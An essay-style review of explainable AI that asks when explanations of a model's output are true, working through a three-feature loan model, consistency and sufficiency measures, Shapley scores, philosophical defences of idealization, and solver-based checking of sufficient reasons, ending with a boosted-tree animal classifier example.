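# Can explanations be true of random and numerical systems? Truthfulness as a requirement on explanations of a system's behaviour

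## What does it mean for an explanation to be true of a system?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why a machine-learning model returned the output it did. A *model* here is a program that takes an input and returns an output. A bank's lending model, for example, takes a description of an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". The facts in the description, such as income or debt, are the *features*, and the applicant whose result someone wants explained is the *instance*. An explanation may be a rule ("refused because income is low"), a set of scores that divide the result among the features, or a counterfactual, which names a change that would have led to a different result. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that laws such as the European Union's AI Act may require such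 explanations.

An explanation can be short, clear and persuasive but wrong about the model, so truthfulness is a separate requirement. An explanation is truthful if its claims about the system are correct for the instance being explained and for every other input it covers. Its *coverage* is the set of inputs that meet its conditions. A *counterexample* is a covered input for which the system returns a different output from the one explained, and a single counterexample makes the explanation false.

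### The system and the world

If a lending model refuses everyone below some income, "refused because of low income" is true of the model, even if most of those people would have repaid. Conversely, "refused because she was likely to default" may be accurate about the applicant but false of a model that never estimated her chance of defaulting. Potyka, Yin and Toni's *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* includes the first point in its definition of faithfulness, the literature's usual word for accuracy about a model. Under that definition, an explanation has to describe what the model actually does, which may not be what we want it to do.

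The two kinds of truth are easy to confuse in practice, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows with Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In explainability, they divide a model's output among its features. The scores depend on what one assumes about features whose values are held back. The "interventional" version breaks the statistical links between features, while the "observational" version keeps them. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Because body mass index correlates with features that the model does use, the observational scores still gave it some of the credit, which is false as a claim about the model.

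Chen and colleagues then tested observational and interventional scores on a model of loan default. For each applicant, they took the features with the highest scores and set them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional scores, because the observational scores were sometimes high for features that the model ignored. Chen and colleagues don't reject observational scores, though, because these recovered more of the right genes in a simulated drug-response task, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response. A biologist doing that task mainly wants to learn about the genes, whereas an applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know about the model. Truthfulness concerns what the applicant needs.

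### A loan model with three features

For example, a model might approve a loan if at least two of three yes-or-no features hold: high income, no debt and long employment. It has eight possible inputs.

| High income | No debt | Long employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve (the instance) |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
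| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The instance is an applicant with a high income, no debt and a short time in her job. Suppose the bank tells her "approved because of high income". This agrees with her case, since she has a high income and got the loan. But the model refuses one of the four inputs with a high income, the applicant with debts and a short time in the job. This counterexample makes the explanation false. Its *precision*, the share of the inputs it covers on which it is right, is three quarters.

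"High income and no debt" covers two inputs, which differ only in length of employment. The model approves both, so the explanation has no counterexample. A set of feature values that guarantees the output is called a sufficient reason, and solvers can compute such sets for many models.

The bank could also list all three features. That explanation can't be wrong because it covers only this instance, but it tells the applicant only that the model approves people exactly like her. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make this point generally by treating an explanation as a region around the instance together with a simple classifier that is meant to match the model inside the region. An explanation whose region is a single point is never wrong but is worthless, while one whose region includes every input needs a simple classifier that could replace the model. An explanation is therefore easy to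 make true when it covers very few inputs, so a report of its accuracy means little without its coverage.

### Agreement, consistency and sufficiency

Someone who asks for a correct explanation might want any of four things. The weakest is agreement on the instance, which "high income" already achieves. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines the next two exactly, for a model *f* and an explainer *e* that assigns to each input *x* some property *e(x)* of that input. In the paper's example, the model names the habitat in a photograph, and the explainer returns "contains a zebra" for a picture of savannah.

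*Consistency* asks that inputs with the same explanation get the same output. If two pictures both receive "contains a zebra" as their explanation, the model should call both savannah. *Sufficiency* asks for the same output wherever the explanation applies. Any picture with a zebra in it should come out as savannah, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". Dasgupta and colleagues define both as probabilities, for a second input *x′* that comes from the distribution of inputs met in practice:

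- consistency at *x* = Pr( *f(x′) = f(x)*, given that *e(x′) = e(x)* )
- sufficiency at *x* = Pr( *f(x′) = f(x)*, given that the property *e(x)* holds of *x′* )

Averaging over all *x* gives the score of the whole explainer.

Consistency and sufficiency would differ for an explainer of the loan model that prints "high income" for the three approved applicants who have one and "no debt" for the approved applicant who doesn't. It prints "low income" for the three refused applicants with low incomes and "in debt" for the one refused applicant with a high income. Every phrase is true of the applicant it is printed for. The explainer's consistency is perfect because it gives each phrase only to applicants with the same result. Its sufficiency is three quarters when all eight inputs are equally likely, because each phrase is also true of one applicant with the opposite result. The refused applicant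 with a high income doesn't lower the consistency of "high income" because the explainer gave her a different phrase.

Perfect sufficiency implies perfect consistency, provided that the explainer only assigns properties that the inputs have. Everyone given the explanation "high income" then has a high income, so the inputs that share an explanation are all among the inputs it applies to. Perfect consistency doesn't imply perfect sufficiency, however. Dasgupta and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a set of conditions that the input meets, on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one 38-year-old farm or fishery worker, the method, at a loose setting, returned conditions that it also gave to 2,364 people in the test data. The model predicted the lower income band for all of them. But the same conditions applied to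 7,438 people, and the model predicted the higher band for 389 of these. At a stricter setting, consistency was again perfect, but the conditions applied to 1,690 people, and the model predicted the higher band for 35 of them.

An explanation is truthful if it is sufficient with no exceptions, which is slightly stricter than having a sufficiency score of 1. The score depends on which inputs occur. If no applicant combines a high income with debts and a short job, "high income" scores 1 for the loan model, but the score falls once such an applicant appears. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend measuring the score again for each population. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. A truthful explanation must hold for every input it covers, whether or not that input occurs, so it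 can leave out inputs from outside a population only if it names that population.

### Why perfect consistency proves so little

SHAP, one of the most popular explanation tools, gives each feature a Shapley score. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, meaning that inputs with identical scores always have identical outputs. This is because the scores for an input add up to the model's output minus a constant that is the same for all inputs.

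If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0 in the loan model, with all eight inputs equally likely, the constant is the average output, ½. For our applicant, the Shapley formula gives +⅓ for high income, +⅓ for no debt and −⅙ for short employment. These add up to ½, and adding the constant gives 1, an approval. An explainer other than SHAP could always score income and debt at zero and put the whole remainder on employment, giving it +½ for everyone approved and −½ for everyone refused. The same proof applies, so this explainer is also perfectly consistent, even though it attributes our applicant's approval entirely to her employment record, the one respect in which she falls short. The observational scores that gave credit to an unused body mass index also have the right total, so they are consistent too.

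Consistency lets someone who sees only the explanation work out the output. Dasgupta and colleagues show that an explainer's consistency equals the accuracy of a particular decoder that guesses the output from the explanation alone. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) call a similar idea validity in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*. An applicant with a letter from the bank already knows the output, so they don't need to work it out from the explanation.

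A second reason to discount the result is that SHAP's scores are so fine-grained that two inputs rarely share them, so there are usually no inputs on which consistency could fail. Across six datasets, between 97% and 100% of the unrounded explanations were unique. The estimated consistency was between 0.0 and 0.03, despite a true value of 1, because the estimator needs repeated explanations and there were almost none. The extreme case in the same experiments is an explainer of film-review classifications that highlights every word of the review, much as the explanation in the lending example lists all three features. This explainer is perfectly consistent and perfectly sufficient by definition, but it scored zero on both estimates.

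Consistency does rule out some methods. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input being explained, can give the same explanation for two inputs with opposite outputs. In an example by Dasgupta and colleagues, the model returns 1 when two numbers have the same sign. LIME gave (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) identical scores, 0.44 for the second number and nothing for the first, although the two inputs differ only in the sign of the first number.

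The question of whether SHAP is sufficient has no clear meaning, because the method doesn't specify which other applicants the scores +⅓, +⅓ and −⅙ apply to. Dasgupta and colleagues consider only consistency for this reason, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave Shapley scores out of their framework because they can find neither a region nor a local classifier that the scores describe. It is hard to call a set of scores true or false at all without knowing which cases they cover.

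### The internal process

The strongest of the four demands is that an explanation correctly describe how the model arrives at its output. Three programs could implement the loan model, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. One counts the favourable facts and compares the total with two, another tests each pair of facts in turn, and the third looks the answer up in the eight-row table. "High income and no debt guarantee approval" is true of all three, but "the model counts favourable facts" is true only of the first.

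Dasgupta and colleagues begin by asking that explanations reflect a classifier's inner workings, but both of their measures compare only outputs. Wolf and colleagues include the model's internal states in their definitions. They call a layer of a neural network consistent with an explainer if inputs with similar explanations also produce similar activity in that layer, and they prove that under mild conditions this property carries over to all later layers. This correlation ties explanations to internal states, but it still falls short of a correct description of the computation.

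A complete and correct account of the process would determine every output, so it would also be sufficient. A partial account, such as "the program reads the income field first", might be true and still leave the output open. It therefore seems reasonable to apply this fourth demand only to explanations that make a claim about the process, which "high income and no debt" does not.

### Soundness and completeness

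Another pair of terms comes from logic, where a system of deduction is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) applied these terms to explanations. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system. An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the real one, and less complete if it leaves out part of the system's reasoning.

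Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in a music recommender that chose songs by the vote of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the actual trees, a less sound one showed a single tree trained to imitate their vote, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. The more complete explanations, among other things, listed more similar listeners and included an overview of the algorithm. Seventeen people took part. Those with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four best scores for understanding the system, and the three lowest ratings of trust came from people whose explanations were complete but unsound. With four or five people to a group, these results are suggestive at most. The distinction itself is the more lasting contribution, because it separates a false explanation from one that merely omits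 something.

Soundness in this sense covers the internal process, so a single tree that reproduced the vote of the 100 trees on every song would still misdescribe how the recommender works. In *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025) define soundness and completeness by behaviour alone. Explaining is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if explanations can be given for the model's outputs on any inputs. They define and measure both properties for feature scores, counterfactuals and rules. Their completeness concerns how many inputs receive an explanation, whereas that of Kulesza and colleagues concerns how much of the system each explanation describes. An explainer that lists all three features for every loan applicant would be both sound and complete by these general definitions, so they don't rule out empty explanations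 either.

The three forms are not equally easy to check for soundness. Rules are the easiest because their coverage is explicit. To check a feature score, one must first decide what the number means. The −⅙ for short employment is correct as an average over combinations of the other features. The applicant would be wrong to conclude from it that a longer job would have changed her result, because the model approves her either way.

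The question of coverage also applies to counterfactuals. For the refused applicant with a high income, debts and short employment, "Clear your debts and the model will approve you" is true if nothing else changes. If her income drops while she is paying off the debts, the model refuses her again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes applicants who assume that such advice will still hold when their other features change, and shows a complex lending model for which this assumption fails. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) offers a remedy similar to replacing "high income" with "high income and no debt". It defines counterfactuals that guarantee a changed prediction beyond the single point that the method returns.

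### What the requirement assumes

One assumption behind all of this is that the system returns a single output for each input. The definitions of consistency and sufficiency compare *f(x′)* with *f(x)*, and the comparison has no fixed answer if either can vary from one run to the next. Dasgupta and colleagues allow for randomness in the explainer by fixing one random seed, the number that determines the random draws, but they don't allow for randomness in the model.

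The other assumption is that somebody can check a claim against a description of the system. For the loan model, the eight-row table is enough. Someone who sees only a sample of decisions and explanations can check much less. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers, one with perfect scores and one with scores of 0.5, and no finite sample is enough to distinguish them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an outside auditor needs more queries as the regions shrink, and in models with many features those regions are often exponentially small. They conclude that users can't audit such a model by pooling their decisions and explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model, for instance to its full specification and parameters.

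## Why demand truth, and can a false explanation still be useful?

The classic argument for demanding truth is older than machine learning. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out what a scientific explanation must contain. In one of its examples, someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, and the mercury first drops and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside the tube. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. This explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The mercury's drop and rise follow logically from these facts and laws.

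Hempel and Oppenheim require this logical connection of every explanation. They also require that the deduction need the laws, that the statements be testable in principle by observation, and that the statements be true. Although scientists can't be certain of a law, Hempel and Oppenheim reject the weaker condition that the evidence strongly support it. Under that condition, an account that fitted all the evidence at first but failed when new evidence arrived would have been a correct explanation until then, whereas people would ordinarily say that it had seemed correct but never was.

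The approval of the loan applicant with a high income, no debt and a short time in her job fits this scheme. The facts are her income and lack of debt, the law is that the model approves everyone with a high income and no debt, and the approval follows. The law is true exactly when the explanation has no counterexample, so truthfulness is Hempel and Oppenheim's truth condition applied to a program. "Approved because of high income" relies on the false law that the model approves everyone with a high income. If the bank had tested that law only on people without debts, it would have found strong support for it, but the explanation in its letter to the applicant would still have been false from the start.

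The truth requirement is easier to meet for programs than for nature. Nobody can observe every thermometer, so physicists have to settle for strong support, but anyone who has the loan model can run all eight inputs. Hempel and Oppenheim limited their essay to laws without exceptions and left out statistical laws, which suits a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

### What people use explanations for

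A developer can avoid an argument based on the meaning of "explanation" by calling her tool something else. The arguments based on use are harder to avoid, because they concern what goes wrong when people act on a false explanation.

Hempel and Oppenheim stress the use of explanations for prediction. In their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have predicted the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" fails this test because it gives no law from which the accident follows and too few of the conditions. An applicant with a refusal letter also wants to predict what the model will do if she applies again. She can do this from the letter only if its description of the model holds beyond her own case.

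Debugging depends on truth in much the same way. The developers of LIME described an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A programmer who learns this can collect pictures of wolves without snow and retrain the classifier. If the classifier had really relied on a photographer's watermark, the same explanation would have led her to correct for snow and miss the actual fault.

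Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Should It Explain Itself?* that an explanation must be accurate if it is to help people contest a decision or do better next time. Someone who appeals against "refused because of low income" will send in her payslips. If the model refused her because of her debts and short employment, the payslips won't address the reasons for the refusal.

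The remaining argument concerns trust. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) makes it with a story about two friends, Bessie and Clive, who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves Bessie and refuses Clive, but its AI gives them both the same reasons: they are between 30 and 45 and earn between 50,000 and 70,000. When they discover this, Clive sues every bank that uses the system, with Bessie as his lawyer.

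Each explanation fits the applicant's own details, so neither would look wrong to someone who saw only that one. But each applicant is a counterexample to the other's explanation. A true explanation of Clive's refusal must give conditions that guarantee a refusal. Since the bank approved Bessie, those conditions must include at least one that Clive meets and she doesn't, perhaps one about his debts. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev invented the friends, but they report that the same thing happens with real models, and very often on some datasets.

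They conclude that explanations like these give people reason for distrust. But Clive would probably have trusted his explanation if he hadn't compared it with Bessie's. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue, with a user study in support, that people overtrust explanations that follow good practice in explainable AI, and that this makes them vulnerable to deceptive ones. If so, users' trust in an explanation is poor evidence that it is true, and a developer who wants that trust to be warranted has to establish the explanation's truth separately.

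### Must every explanation of a black box be wrong?

These arguments would be pointless if true explanations were impossible, and Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, comes close to claiming that they are. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. She follows common usage in defining an explanation as a separate model, usually called a surrogate, that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

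Rudin holds that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". Let *f* be the black box and *g* the surrogate. If *g(x) = f(x)* for every input *x*, the surrogate can replace the black box. Otherwise, *g(x) ≠ f(x)* for some input, and the surrogate is false for that input. When the stakes are high, she advises using models that people can understand directly.

This reasoning is valid only for explanations that assign an output to every input, as a surrogate does. "High income and no debt guarantee approval" gives the output for only two of the eight possible applicants, so it can be much simpler than the model without contradicting it anywhere. Rudin's definition assumes that an explanation covers every input, so her argument doesn't rule out true statements that cover only some of them.

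It also doesn't quite rule out true surrogates. The vote of a hundred decision trees might always agree with one short rule, which would then be a true and simple account of the model's behaviour. Rudin would reply that the bank should replace the trees with the rule. That is sensible advice, but not a reason to call the rule false.

Partial truths can also be too long to use. A complicated model may have no short ones, and an applicant can do little with a list of forty conditions. Models that people can read don't fully avoid this problem, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue with a second story. A branch manager called May B. Long adopts an interpretable model and finds that its explanations are needlessly long and that applicants complain about them.

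A decision tree for the loan model shows how this happens. Suppose the tree tests employment first, then income, then debt. Our applicant's path through it reads "short employment, high income, no debt: approve". This is true, since the model approves everyone who meets all three conditions. But the first condition is redundant, and including it suggests that her short employment counted in her favour. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which often more than 80% of the paths in a tree contained unnecessary conditions. They therefore require an explanation to be minimal as well as true, so that removing any condition would break the guarantee.

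### The case for useful falsehoods

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, think truth is the wrong standard for the explanations people want from machines. Asked "Why is that car red?", one could answer that it reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, or that the dealer had no other colour. Which of these explains anything depends on who is asking. A listener who has never heard of wavelengths learns nothing from the first. In their account, a reason explains if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the listener act in a more informed way. It need not be true, but it must at least approximate the truth.

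Their main argument comes from the history of science. During the twentieth century, physicists developed a series of models of the atom, including Thomson's, Rutherford's and Bohr's, and philosophers of science describe each as having more explanatory power than the one before. If only true statements explain, the superseded models explained nothing, and it makes no sense to say explanatory power increased.

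Besold and Uckelman think an explanation must do more than satisfy the listener. Someone who is told that Zeus causes thunder may be satisfied, and can even act on it by offering a sacrifice, but they call this a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. For AI, they therefore ask for explanations that are "sufficiently truthful", and deliberately leave open how much truth is sufficient. This is a large gap, because we can't tell whether "approved because of high income", which is right for three quarters of the applicants it covers, would pass.

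One of their examples also proves less than they need. They mention a doctor who spares a patient complicated or worrying details that don't matter in the end. The truth condition already allows this, because an explanation that leaves things out can still be sound without being complete, in the terms of Kulesza and colleagues.

Philosophers of science have a more exact version of the case, which relies on *idealizations*, deliberate distortions in a theory or model. Catherine Elgin, in her book *True Enough* (2017), defends the view that such falsehoods can contribute to real understanding. The standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law treats the particles of the gas as if they didn't interact, and all real particles do. Physicists can correct for this by adding terms:

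*PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …*

Here *B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas *n/V* is small, so the added terms almost vanish and the ideal law is nearly exact. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that the short equation also shows that interactions make practically no difference under these conditions, which the long one obscures. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, she calls this *minimalist* idealization, in which the scientist distorts only what makes no difference to the result. At high pressure the interactions do make a difference, and physicists switch to another law.

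Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME idealize a black box in this way. In Sullivan's summary, they simplify the model, flag the features that make the difference, and focus on one causal pattern. When LIME gives a feature no weight, this may be false of the model, because a large change in that feature could alter the output. But an applicant can often make only small changes, and for those the zero weight may be a good guide. Fleisher grants that a surrogate computes something different from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He argues that people can still learn from it, since the same objection would apply to the gas law. Andrés Páez had already argued in 2019 that explainable AI should aim at understanding, that simplified surrogate models can provide it, and that a requirement of strict truth is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models.

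In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a related position about trust, replying to the worry that nobody can trust an opaque system without knowing what caused its outputs. He observes that even science done entirely by humans can't remove the risk of error from its conclusions. This is a good reason not to insist on certainty, but it doesn't justify accepting falsehood because, as Hempel and Oppenheim argued, one can require an explanation to be true while being unsure whether it is.

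A more radical objection is that matching the model is the wrong test. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake review detection, contrasts that test with approaches that judge an explanation by how people interpret it in practice. In the study, explanations that exposed the model's internals could seem opaque or arbitrary to users. But the study doesn't recommend abandoning the connection to the model, because more user-friendly explanations risk becoming stories only weakly related to what the model did.

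### Telling an idealization from a deception

Accepting some falsehoods requires a way to recognise the unacceptable ones. Sullivan compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution built by the Dutch health institute, RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later removed this assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the gas law is wrong about something that hardly affects the pressure, whereas the nitrogen model was wrong about how much roads contribute, which was one of the things people used it to find out.

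Sullivan turns this contrast into a series of checks on an explanation method:

- The explanation needs a purpose that suits the setting.
- The kind of idealization has to be justified for that purpose.
- There has to be a rule, derived from the aims of that kind of idealization, that the method can pass or fail.
- The people who receive the explanation have to understand its purpose and its limits.

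She discusses several possible rules for minimalist idealization. One, which she calls *map*, requires the surrogate and the model to give the same output on every input. Another, *elimination*, requires the model's decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed from the instance. Either rule can be weakened so that it has to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

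Suppose a surrogate for the loan model approves people who have a high income and no debt, and refuses everyone else. It fails *map* because it agrees with the model on only six of the eight inputs. The model approves the two applicants with long employment and just one other point in their favour, but the surrogate refuses them. If the eight inputs are equally likely, the two agree 75% of the time, and Sullivan thinks that even 80% may be too low for this purpose.

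*Elimination* gives results that vary by applicant. The surrogate treats employment as irrelevant, which is correct for our approved applicant because the model approves her whatever her employment. If removing a feature means letting it take any value, passing this test amounts to having a sufficient reason, so the strictest test for a good idealization coincides here with the requirement of truth. The surrogate fails the test for the refused applicant with a high income, debts and short employment, because she would get the loan if she had been in her job longer. It passes for the four applicants whose income and debts both favour approval or both favour refusal, and fails for the other four.

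Whether these failures matter depends on the purpose. A bank employee who is choosing customers for a guaranteed loan offer can rely on the surrogate, because the model approves everyone the surrogate approves, and the surrogate's mistakes only leave some people out. For a refused applicant, the same surrogate is deceptive. It implies that her debts are the obstacle and that employment doesn't matter, so she would miss one of her two routes to a loan. As with the nitrogen model, the distortion affects what she wants to know.

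Sullivan judges the leading methods unfavourably if they aim at minimalist idealization. LIME's developers said its purpose was trust, which may not require users to understand the reasoning. In one comparison, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box. Researchers have also built models that make LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests for elimination. She notes that Fleisher shows what these methods aim at but does not show that they succeed.

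As one remedy, she considers using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. But the explanations may conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. She suspects that this approach would confuse ordinary users and may suit only engineers auditing a model.

Defenders of counterfactual explanations claim that they can't be false, because the method takes them from the model itself. Sullivan answers that somebody still has to choose which of many counterfactuals to present. "Clear your debts and the model will approve you" may be true without telling an applicant that her gender counted most against her. Sullivan would allow the bank to give such advice as a recommendation if it made clear that the advice doesn't explain why the model refused her.

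### When the explainer has something to gain

The freedom to choose matters most when the two parties want different things. Raidl and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Cancer detection is cooperative, because the programmer, doctor and patient all want a system that detects cancer early and gives plausible reasons for its diagnosis. A loan application is adversarial, because the bank and the applicant have opposed interests, and the bank has little to gain from an explanation that casts doubt on its decision.

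The comparison with physics is weakest here because a model, unlike a gas, has a developer who may have an interest in how it is explained. Raidl and colleagues argue that a complex decision usually has many plausible explanations, and that the one produced depends on the training data, the precise shape of the model's decision boundary and the explanation algorithm. The developer controls all three, so she can arrive at an explanation that sounds reasonable and is hard to contest. They think an outsider can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the prediction, and that more sophisticated deceptions will go undetected.

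Requiring truth doesn't remove this freedom. In the loan model, an applicant with a low income, debts and short employment has three sufficient reasons for her refusal, because any two of these facts guarantee it. Suppose short employment is mostly a sign of youth, and the bank fears a complaint about age discrimination. It can tell her "low income and debts", which is true, and never mention employment.

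But requiring explanations to be true does limit what the bank can say. The refused applicant with a high income has only one minimal sufficient reason, her debts together with her short employment, so the bank can't give her a true and sufficient explanation without mentioning employment. The first applicant would have the same protection if the bank had to list all her sufficient reasons. Checking such a list requires access to the model, which is why Raidl and colleagues' pessimism about testing applies mainly to people who see only predictions and explanations.

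Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that deceptive explanations result not only from bad intentions but also from technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities. A bank might install LIME in good faith and still send letters like the ones Bessie and Clive received.

### What a defensible falsehood requires

The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. Defenders of idealizations don't defend concealed ones. Physicists know where the gas law stops working, and Sullivan asks that bank customers, who lack that training, learn the limits of the explanations they receive. Those who insist on truth can accept a disclosed approximation, because disclosure changes the claim. "This rule agrees with the model on six of the eight kinds of applicant, and the model approves everyone whom the rule approves" is a true statement about a partly false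 surrogate.

Disclosing a falsehood isn't enough if it concerns something the user relies on. A note that the rule matches the model three times out of four would be accurate, but the refused applicant still wouldn't learn that more time in her job would get her the loan. Sullivan would reject the explanation because it distorts something that makes a difference to the decision, and Hempel and Oppenheim would reject it because it is false.

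## How is an explanation checked against a deterministic model, and how often do common methods fail?

The eight-row table is enough to check any explanation of the loan model, but a model with 30 yes-or-no features would need a table of more than a billion rows. Researchers write models of that size as a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and give them to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can hold together. The solver searches for a counterexample, which would show that the explanation is false. If it proves that none exists, the explanation is true.

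### What a sufficient reason is

Let *f* be the model, *v* the instance and *S* a set of features. *S* is a sufficient reason for the output *f(v)* if the following holds for every possible input *x*:

*if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)*

The features outside *S* can take any value. For the approved applicant with a high income, no debt and a short time in her job, the set {income, debt} meets this condition but the set {income} doesn't.

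The set of all features always meets the condition, so most researchers also require *S* to be minimal. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call any set that meets the condition a "weak abductive explanation" and a minimal one an "abductive explanation". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* mentions that minimal sets are also called "prime implicant explanations".

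### Finding one by deletion

The usual way to find a minimal sufficient reason is to start with everything and remove what isn't needed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver for an input that agrees with the instance on the features still fixed but gets a different output.
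4. If there is such an input, fix the feature again and keep it. If there isn't, leave it free.
5. Go on to the next feature until each has had its turn. The features that are still fixed are the explanation.

For the approved applicant, the procedure needs three questions.

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | no debt, short employment | low income, no debt, short employment: refuse | keep |
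| Debt | high income, short employment | high income, debts, short employment: refuse | keep |
| Employment | high income, no debt | none | drop |

The result is "high income and no debt". One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs for the solver to check, so a counterexample that made the procedure keep income at the start is still a counterexample at the end.

The order in which the procedure frees the facts can change the reason it finds. An applicant with all three facts in her favour has three minimal sufficient reasons, one for each pair of facts. If the procedure frees her income first, it ends with "no debt and long employment", and if it frees her employment first, it ends with "high income and no debt". In larger models, minimal reasons can also differ in length. Finding the shortest one is much harder than finding any minimal one, and in the worst case the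 number of solver calls grows exponentially.

Checking an explanation from another source takes only one call to the solver. The solver fixes the features the explanation names, lets the others vary, and searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that the model classifies differently. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the solver can always answer quickly. Neural networks require more complex constraints and can take far longer to check.

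A minimal sufficient reason can still apply to very few instances if its features are numbers. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, give the example of a medical explanation that applies to patients who are exactly 180 cm tall and 56 years old. It would be more informative if it also held for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60. Their method runs the deletion procedure, then widens each exact value into a range that stops just short of the nearest value at which the output could change. Widening one feature's range as far as possible may leave no room to widen the others. A version that widens the ranges in two rounds covered up to 72.6% more instances and took about 56% longer.

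### Three methods that only sample

Most of the popular explanation methods work by running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs, without examining its constraints. They can therefore be used on any model, including one whose internals are secret.

- LIME asks the model about many random variations of the instance and fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to variations close to the instance. The linear model's weights are the explanation, although, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out, nothing forces this model to match the original even on the instance itself.
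- Anchors tests candidate rules on random inputs that meet their conditions, until it is confident that a rule's precision is above a chosen threshold. Among the rules that pass, it looks for the one with the widest coverage, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes.
- SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley score by fixing some features at the instance's values, averaging the output over values of the others, and recording how the average moves when one more feature is fixed. The version that people mostly use, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), is the interventional one.

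None of these methods can rule out a counterexample that it hasn't happened to sample.

### The pit viper and the toad

Ignatiev (2020), in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, shows what can go wrong with a boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. Such a model adds up scores from small decision trees and picks the class with the highest total. This one has one tree per class, and each tree tests one condition.

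| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 | −0.055 | **0.008** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
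| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 | **0.029** | −0.044 |

The model correctly classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An ordinary bird is also a counterexample, because it meets the four conditions and its feathers give "bird" the highest score. Two of the conditions concern hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use.

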